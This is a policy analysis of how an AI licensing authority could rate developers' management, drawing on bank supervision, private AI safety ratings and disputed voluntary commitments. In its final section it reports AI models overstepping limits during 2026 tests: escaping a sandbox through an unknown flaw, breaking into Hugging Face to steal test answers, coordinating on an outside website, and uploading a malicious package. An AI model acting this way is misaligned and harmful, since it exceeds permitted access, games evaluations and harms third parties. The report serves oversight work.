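In May the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), which coordinates the bank regulators, proposed the first major revision of the CAMELS ratings in 30 years. The proposal would narrow the management component and reduce its influence on the composite rating, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) describes how it would do this, partly by ending the special consideration for management and by tying management ratings to material financial risk.

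Some banks wanted further changes. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reported in August that the industry was asking for tighter limits on downgrades and perhaps an end to management ratings. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) lists double counting among the complaints in comments on the proposal. If a bank plans badly for withdrawals, examiners may lower both its liquidity and management scores for the same fault. Banks also have limited means of objecting, because they generally cannot challenge a confidential rating in public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CAMELS Reform Arrives*, 2026).

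Supervisors, banks and credit unions shared a different objection, that the proposal did not define "material financial risk". In *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, Campbell (2026) reported that they feared the ambiguity would cause problems for both sides. In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi (2026) argued that less scrutiny of management would make regulators miss clear signs of future trouble.

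The SVB case supports Rossi's argument for the years before 2022. Interest rates were still low, the bank was profitable, and the visible warnings were an immature risk department and controls that had not kept up with growth. An examiner who had to show likely financial harm would have found it even harder to lower the management score in 2021. Once rates rose, examiners would have focused on the bonds much sooner under a rule that put financial risk first. The reforms would therefore probably have improved supervision in the bank's last year but weakened it in the three years before.

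The council finished its revision on December 4, 2026. The final version keeps the six components and focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The council has recommended that its member agencies adopt the revision, which does not take effect until they do (FFIEC, 2026). The OCC expects to publish its own proposal shortly and will apply the existing ratings until it has adopted changes (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

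### What an AI supervisor should copy and avoid

An AI authority could sensibly copy the separate management score, with published criteria and automatic consequences. SVB's supervisors hesitated over almost every step they had to choose and justify, but the restrictions of September 2022 followed automatically from the ratings, within weeks of the downgrade. A law could similarly bar a developer rated 3 for management from starting a training run larger than any of its previous ones until its rating returns to 2.

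The authority should not let good results improve a developer's management score. The equivalent of SVB's profits would be two years without a serious incident, or a model that had passed all its evaluations. Either might show that the company is well run, but a careless company could have the same record by luck. To limit the influence of results, one team could score management before seeing the evaluation results or the incident record. A second team could then compare the score with both and ask about any mismatch.

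America's new emphasis on material financial risk would not work well in AI licensing. Bank regulators can reasonably require evidence of likely financial harm because a bank's accounts provide some, but a developer's accounts do not show how dangerous its models are. If officials had to show likely material harm before criticising a developer's board, they would usually need evaluation results, and a licence based on management would in practice become one based on tests.

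Without such a threshold, examiners need some other constraint on their judgment. Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, argues that regulators should keep assessing management but agree with banks and others on what counts as evidence and on some illustrative metrics. This proposal is an opinion and has not been tested, but an AI authority could try it cheaply. For instance, it could score a developer on the share of its known safety faults that staff fixed on time and that had not returned six months later.

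The regulator should also watch for changes in how a developer measures its own risks. Suppose a company's safety framework allows no more than five serious security incidents a year, and after the fourth it adopts a narrower definition of "serious". The regulator should still ask for the count under the old definition, even though there may be a good reason for the new one. When SVB changed its assumptions about deposits, its supervisors could likewise have asked for the results under the old assumptions.

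Ratings of AI developers should expire quickly. If a bank's rating can become less accurate than its published accounts within two quarters, a developer that releases several models a year might need a new rating every six months. The authority should rate a company from scratch when it moves into a stricter category, so that new examiners don't feel bound by their predecessors' opinion. The new examiners should start work before the company crosses the threshold. SVB's new team wasn't complete until more than a year after the bank crossed its threshold, and by then the bank had added about $50 billion in assets.

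With perhaps ten developers to supervise, an authority could have two teams rate each one independently and compare their reasons only afterwards. This would not prove either team right, but a developer rated 2 by one team and 4 by the other would clearly need another look, and over time the authority would learn whether one team was always more lenient.

Examiners also need to rank their findings, because a board cannot tell from a list of 31 open findings which of them could destroy the company. When a finding is urgent, examiners should seek temporary protection while the company works on a permanent solution. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors could have sought such protection in May 2022, for example by limiting the bank's risk-taking or requiring an independent review. If a developer had no head of information security for eight months, the authority could insist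 that a named director approve every transfer of model weights until somebody filled the post.

Bank ratings are secret partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. When officials were preparing to downgrade SVB, they considered removing him from the board, but kept him partly because his removal might have revealed the bank's condition. The Federal Reserve OIG heard no evidence that he had influenced supervision, but thought the arrangement looked bad. An AI authority could keep developers' executives off its governing bodies. It would also have less need for secrecy, because AI companies have no depositors to frighten. One suggestion for banks is to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days, and an AI authority could do the same with management scores, leaving out details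 that would help an attacker. Publication would make a low score more damaging to the company, so examiners would probably face more pressure to give a 2.

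## Using independent ratings of AI developers

Several private organisations publish grades of AI developers, but no government official grades them as examiners grade banks. The private grades cover some of what a licensing authority would want to know, such as who can stop a release and whether staff can safely report concerns. But the raters cannot make a company hand over its records, so they rely mostly on what developers choose to publish.

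### What the main ratings measure

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The latest edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from safety frameworks to harm that products have already caused. The institute's staff collect evidence from public sources and from a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades.

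The governance domain is narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mandate. A separate domain, on safety frameworks, covers who makes decisions about risk.

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, looks more closely at management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Within each group, some criteria count for more than others. SaferAI's researchers did all the scoring without surveying the companies, and two of them checked the first drafts for consistency. A firm promise in a framework earned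 more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

The median company scored 18%. Only Anthropic had anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, so a company could score well by being open about careless practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM came first with 95 points, and the average was about 41. Many of the indicators concern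 training data, energy and usage statistics. Only a handful concern how the company is run, such as how it divides computing power among its teams and whether anyone reviews a model before release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored, but does not grade them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. An official could use the comparison to see how common a commitment is without accepting anyone's view of how much it should count.

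The table covers the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index. A dash means that the rater did not score the company.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, governance | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | 34% | 49% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | 33% | 35% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C− | 20% | 11% | 41 |
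| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 21% | 15% | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | – | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | 16% | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | – | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | – | – | 18 |

The SaferAI figures come from the paper. SaferAI has since updated the ratings on its website, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

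### How far the raters agree

Five developers appear in all three ratings, and all three rank Anthropic first and xAI last among them. Of the ten possible pairs of these developers, the AI Safety Index orders nine the same way as SaferAI and nine the same way as the Transparency Index. SaferAI and the Transparency Index order eight pairs the same way.

The raters' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they read many of the same documents. The Future of Life Institute's own panel did its grading, but the institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the domain on safety frameworks. If a developer published a misleading framework, all the raters might make the same mistake. No one has shown what score would make a company fit to hold a licence. Anthropic's first-place scores were C+, 34% and 46 points out of 100.

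The raters disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, with 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, both put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in each framework, whereas the other raters also considered safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework sets out specific catastrophic scenarios and the steps that could lead to each. Google DeepMind's framework had become vaguer. In an earlier version, the company said it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, after red-teaming and changes to its threat models. In the next version, it said only that it might do so "if deemed necessary".

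That explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. The institute's panel graded the frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI and still preferred Google DeepMind's, giving it a C and Meta's a C−. The panel had more recent evidence, and its members could weigh the headings as they liked. SaferAI scored Meta higher on analysing risks and governing the process, but Google DeepMind higher on reducing risks, by 27% to 20%. If SaferAI had given risk reduction double weight, Google DeepMind would probably have come out just ahead. An authority should care less about which company ranks higher than about their governance scores, which were both below SaferAI's median of 20%.

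### How disclosure changes a score

A company can raise its Transparency Index score considerably by answering questions. In October 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on what they had already published, and the average score was 37. For the next edition they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Seven months later the average was 58. The companies in the index had changed too, but Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to new disclosures, which covered about 17 indicators per company. Some companies gained points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data. There is little reason to think that the companies became better run in those seven months, although they did become more open.

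The average fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers had replaced many of the indicators. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Much of that gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses and scored far above everyone else. Anthropic did not submit a report but outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

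The effect of answering the AI Safety Index survey is harder to isolate. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI answered the survey and scored 1.17, while Meta did not answer and scored 1.10. For the next edition, Meta answered and its score rose to 1.32, while xAI did not answer and its score fell to 0.65. But Meta had also published a more detailed framework, and reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of children. Still, answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, and it lets a company tell reviewers about policies it has not published.

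Developers object that the ratings miss much of what they do. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the *Guardian* that reports from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not cover all of the company's safety work. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more than it writes down. They reply that frameworks exist to let outsiders hold developers to account, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They also recognise that detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, but consider this part of being accountable.

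The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

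The opposite error is also possible, because a developer can earn points for a promise and then break it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limits. A licensing authority could avoid both errors by asking for the records behind a developer's framework, which none of these raters can demand.

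### The record of commercial governance ratings

Investors have long been able to buy ratings of how well ordinary companies are governed. The firms that sold them claimed that a good rating predicted fewer accounting scandals and better performance. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the ratings*, tested those claims by comparing ratings that four rating firms issued in 2005 with the rated companies' outcomes through 2007, as IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008) describes. The outcomes included corrections to published accounts, shareholder lawsuits, operating performance and stock returns.

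The ratings did not predict these outcomes accurately or strongly enough to support what most of the firms claimed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?* reports that the few correlations found were very small, and that Larcker said they did not seem useful. In *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Gwynne quotes Gow's message to the rating firms' clients: "Don't pay for this stuff." RiskMetrics, one of the four firms, also advised shareholders how to vote, but Daines and colleagues found little or no relation between its ratings and its voting advice.

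One likely reason is that commercial raters applied similar lists of good features to thousands of very different companies. A company can also adopt a visible feature, such as a chief risk officer, without changing how it makes decisions.

Companies may also change useful arrangements to please raters. *Corporate Governance Ratings Debunked* (2008), a memo in the archive of the takeover-defense lawyer Martin Lipton, notes that the brewer Anheuser-Busch fell to a hostile bid soon after it gave up staggered elections for its directors in the name of "best practices". Staggered elections would have stopped a buyer from replacing the whole board at once. But the shareholders received well above the earlier market price, so not everyone would call this a failure of governance.

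AI raters have some advantages over these firms. They study about a dozen companies closely and do not sell their ratings to investors. But nobody can yet test them the way Daines and colleagues tested the commercial ratings, because there are too few frontier developers and the catastrophes that matter most have not happened. An authority should treat the AI ratings as unproven and not assume a company with a C is less likely to cause a disaster than one with a D.

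### How an authority could use the ratings

Officials can most safely use these ratings to find questions to ask developers. For example, both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the agreement of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews dangerous capabilities. Officials could ask OpenAI for every case in which its leaders did this, and why. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of senior executives, which officials could settle in one meeting. SaferAI has published its reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 of its scores, giving officials a long list of possible weaknesses at almost no cost.

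Officials may inspect only what the raters have examined. The institute says its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and developers would soon learn to prepare good answers to familiar criticisms. Officials should therefore write their own inspection plan first and use the ratings to fill gaps in it.

An authority could also compare the outside grades with its own. If it had given a developer's management a 2 and the institute's panel had given the same company an F for governance, examiners should find out why. As with evaluation results, they should decide their own score before looking at the outside grade. They would also have to use the institute's governance grade for the comparison, because its overall grade includes results from tests of the models. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so examiners could not tell whether a C meant that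 all the reviewers agreed or that one gave a B and another a D.

Old ratings could also be misleading. SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to a policy the company replaced in February 2026, and the 2025 Transparency Index scored Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3.

Making a minimum grade a condition of the licence would be much riskier. If the law had required a C in the latest AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have qualified, and no company would have met a requirement of a B. Small errors in the ratings could also decide whether a company gets a licence. The institute's report gives OpenAI both a C and a C+ for the same score of 2.28, and SaferAI's paper gives G42, an Abu Dhabi company, both 38% and 42% for governance.

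A pass mark would also encourage developers to write commitments to satisfy the raters. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 51% by adopting the best commitment any competitor has made on each criterion. A developer could do much of that in a few weeks by copying text, and SaferAI would not know whether the commitments were well designed or followed. California's SB 53 partly offsets this incentive by penalising developers that break their commitments.

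American regulators have given private ratings legal force before. From 1975 they used credit ratings in rules on how much capital securities firms had to hold. Rating agencies later gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, does not seem to want such a role for its ratings permanently. He said in 2024 that SaferAI's ratings were filling a gap until governments made their own assessments, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

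Raters also have policy positions and outside ties. The Future of Life Institute organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Its index now includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed that statement. If all ten indicators in that domain counted equally, this one and the indicator for answering the institute's survey would together make up about 3% of the overall grade. That is too little to explain the large gaps between companies, but a licence that depended on the grade would also depend slightly on support for a political campaign. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose the panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw.

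A dispute about Anthropic shows how policy views can affect a grade. In version 3 of its safety policy, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly argued that risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. SaferAI's researchers credited the company with explaining the change at length. The institute's panel argued that a promise to pause should not depend on competitors, and one reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Officials may well agree with the panel, but they should settle such questions openly in the licence rules rather than by relying on somebody else's grade.

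Rating and advising the same company is a more familiar conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed this, and the framework may deserve its place. But an authority that relied formally on a rater would have to forbid it from advising the companies it rates. The authority would also need rules about the rater's staff taking jobs at those companies. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the transparency team had settled its scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

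A licence could use the ratings formally without setting a pass mark. It could require a developer to respond in writing to any factual criticism of its governance published by a recognised rater, and to attach the relevant records. The grade would have no legal effect, but the developer could lose its licence for a false answer. The authority would then get more reliable answers than it can from a voluntary survey.

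## Weighing past breaches of voluntary safety commitments

Outside raters mostly score what a developer has promised, but a licensing authority would also want to know whether the developer kept those promises when they became inconvenient. Since 2023, the leading companies have made many public safety commitments that no law required. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments in the past two years. An authority could not refuse a licence on such a general charge, so it would have to examine each promise separately.

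### From a broken promise to a finding

Officials should start with the exact words of the promise, including any deadline or condition, because many arguments about broken promises are about wording. They can then decide whether the company kept the promise, broke it, kept it late or changed it. A company that openly amends a promise before it takes effect has not broken it, but an amendment made in the same week the old wording would have taken effect deserves some suspicion.

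The seriousness of a breach depends on what protection the public lost and for how long. A report published three weeks late matters much less than a monitoring system that nobody switched on. Officials should also check whether the company repeated the breach. One failure may come from inexperience, but a second of the same kind suggests that managers knew the cause and did not fix it. Finally, officials should check whether the company itself reported the failure and whether its account was complete and true.

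Bank supervisors give an allegation against a director more weight as the evidence for it gets stronger, and an AI authority could treat allegations against a company in the same way. Unlike journalists and campaigners, the authority could demand the company's records. It should show the company a draft of any finding and let it respond.

### Five disputed commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. According to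 Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not comment at the time. In August 2024, NDTV reported, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

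The original announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. But "safety efforts" is a much broader category, which could include stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. One of Kahn's sources also said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth.

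On that last reading OpenAI has until July 2027, so an authority could not yet say that it had broken the promise, only that it had later widened the promise and had not shown how much it had delivered. The amount of computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed number, and the company could produce a record of how much of it went to superintelligence research. OpenAI has bought far more capacity since, so keeping the promise now would take a much smaller share of its computing power, but it would also help less than it would have in 2023, when the team needed the chips.

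Google's case is simpler and less serious. In 2023 it committed to the White House to publish reports on the capabilities and safety of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until April 16. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. At that point it had also not published a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. When 60 British parliamentarians accused the company that August of breaking a separate international commitment, it replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

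The White House text set no deadline for the reports, which counts in Google's favor. Still, the public could use the model for three weeks without any account of its risks, and labeling the release "experimental" did not make it safer. An authority might record this as a delay, note that it happened with two models, and ask for a rule on when reports are due.

xAI missed a deadline that it had chosen for itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it agreed, with 15 other companies, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft on time, but the draft covered only unspecified future models. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, which meant by May 10. The final framework appeared on August 20, more than three months late. xAI did not publicly acknowledge the missed date when it passed. A late document is a fairly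 minor matter, but xAI gave no explanation, and it had released Grok 4 without a model card that July.

Anthropic has mostly changed its commitments rather than missed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had fallen short of the letter of the policy several times in the first year, for example by finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more capable models to no longer cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model the standard applied to. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

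Anthropic deserves credit for publishing each version of the policy and for voluntarily disclosing lapses that outsiders would probably never have found. The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to excuse, because a company that can narrow a standard just before having to meet it has not really bound itself. An authority should ask when Anthropic first realised that it might not meet the old standard, and who approved the new one.

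The fifth dispute involves a legal duty as well as a promise, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

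OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had indicated, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded, that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

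No court or agency has found a breach, and OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always meant. But OpenAI published the clarification only when it released the model, and it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In a letter that August, Rep. Casar and other members of the House of Representatives pointed out that OpenAI had promised to develop such measurements nearly a year earlier (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A licensing authority could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

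The table shows how an authority might record the five cases before asking the companies for their files.

| Commitment | What happened | Company's reply | Repeated? | Provisional finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for superintelligence alignment | The main team reportedly got far less | The promise covered safety work across the company | Refusals reportedly continued until the team closed | Not yet due; widened afterwards; no public accounts |
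| Google: safety reports on significant new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came three weeks late | The release was experimental and Google had tested the model | Yes, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Late; modest harm |
| xAI: a safety framework | Draft on time, final version over three months late | No public acknowledgement at the deadline | Later released Grok 4 without a model card | Late; poor candour |
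| Anthropic: security standards and a pause if safeguards fell behind | Narrowed the standard in 2025, dropped the unilateral pause in 2026 | Pausing alone would achieve little | Yes | Openly amended; timing of the 2025 change needs explaining |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for high-risk models | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | They apply only to models with long-range autonomy | The question returned in July 2026 | Disputed; wording clarified only at release |

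### Studies of compliance

Cases like these become known because somebody complained, so they may give a distorted picture. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead examined the full set of eight commitments that sixteen companies had signed between July 2023 and July 2024. They broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved their disagreements.

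The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed about a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17%. (The results section of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit only the lower figure.)

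A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. Conversely, many of the fourteen companies that got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images got them because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it.

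An authority should therefore read the scores as a measure of how well companies document their promises. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, yet two of the five disputes above are about OpenAI. The individual indicators are more useful than the totals. For example, only Google and Inflection, and not OpenAI, could show that they empowered their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues took this to mean giving an identified team either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Anthropic reported a programme for detecting insider threats, and officials could ask the other 15 companies whether they had one.

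The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it did not score the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to count. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. METR found that 12 companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the original deadline, so eight of the 20 had apparently not kept their commitment to do so. The signatories had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By METR's count, nine of the 12 policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for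 halting development. At most 40% of the signatories had therefore put their most important promise in writing. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a company whose policy had halting conditions could still ignore them.

### The break-ins of 2026

Last summer several developers' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents are some evidence of what the models can do, but an authority judging management would be more interested in how each company had set up its tests and what it said afterwards.

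The largest case involved OpenAI. In July it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses for customers. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software their test machines used to install packages. They used the flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

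Five days is fairly quick, and OpenAI's first account included unflattering details such as the missing safeguards. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It shut down the unreleased prototype involved and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is a candid admission, but it also means that OpenAI had a suitable detection system and was not using it.

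Later reports made the disclosure look less complete. In a September letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had coordinated there for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and cut off access. Blumenthal also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside review and supplied data from only one week. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

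If OpenAI did know about the website in June, its silence in July would count more heavily against its fitness than the break-in. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale, which could be true even if it had left out many smaller events. An authority would need to know what OpenAI's managers knew on July 21 and what investigators had learned by September.

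OpenAI's accounts also seem to conflict on how it discovered the activity. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered it internally. The California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both could be partly right if staff noticed odd traffic but did not understand it until Hugging Face contacted them. An official with access to the logs could probably settle the question in an afternoon by comparing the times of the first internal alert and Hugging Face's first message.

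The incident also reopened the February dispute about OpenAI's safety framework. The models had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue again that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and pointed to its continuing review. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models past the threshold, but he conceded that the wording left room for argument. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify.

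The other companies' incidents are smaller, as far as is known. Anthropic disclosed four between July 30 and September 9. It concluded that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and that they had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but its assessment did not cover a further incident that British government testers reported. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

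| Company | First public acknowledgement | What the company disclosed | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21, five days after the victim's own announcement | Cause, missing safeguards, other accounts; later a technical report | Earlier incidents, when managers knew, limits on the outside review |
| Anthropic | July 30, with more cases up to September 9 | Four incidents and a judgment that its models had misbehaved | When each incident happened and when staff noticed it |
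| Meta | August | Confirmed a break-in during testing | Dates, scale and cause |
| Google | September | Confirmed break-ins at three companies | Dates, scale and cause |

Anthropic's account is probably the most self-critical of the four, and OpenAI's is the most detailed. The other three companies acknowledged their incidents after OpenAI did, and they may have searched their records only once OpenAI's case was in the news. If so, publicity about a rival led them to incidents that their own monitoring should have caught. But the order of the acknowledgements is a poor measure of speed. A better measure is the time between staff first noticing an incident and the company telling the victim, which an authority could require every licensee to report.

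The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not establish that the companies ignored their pledges to stop, although the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites them as evidence of this. The pledges depended on thresholds that the companies may or may not have crossed, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its unilateral version in February. Altman said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had paused training after it detected the incident, although members of Congress were still asking him in August which models he meant. OpenAI also shelved a model that September over its safety tests, which an authority should count in its favour.

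California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI took such behaviour seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

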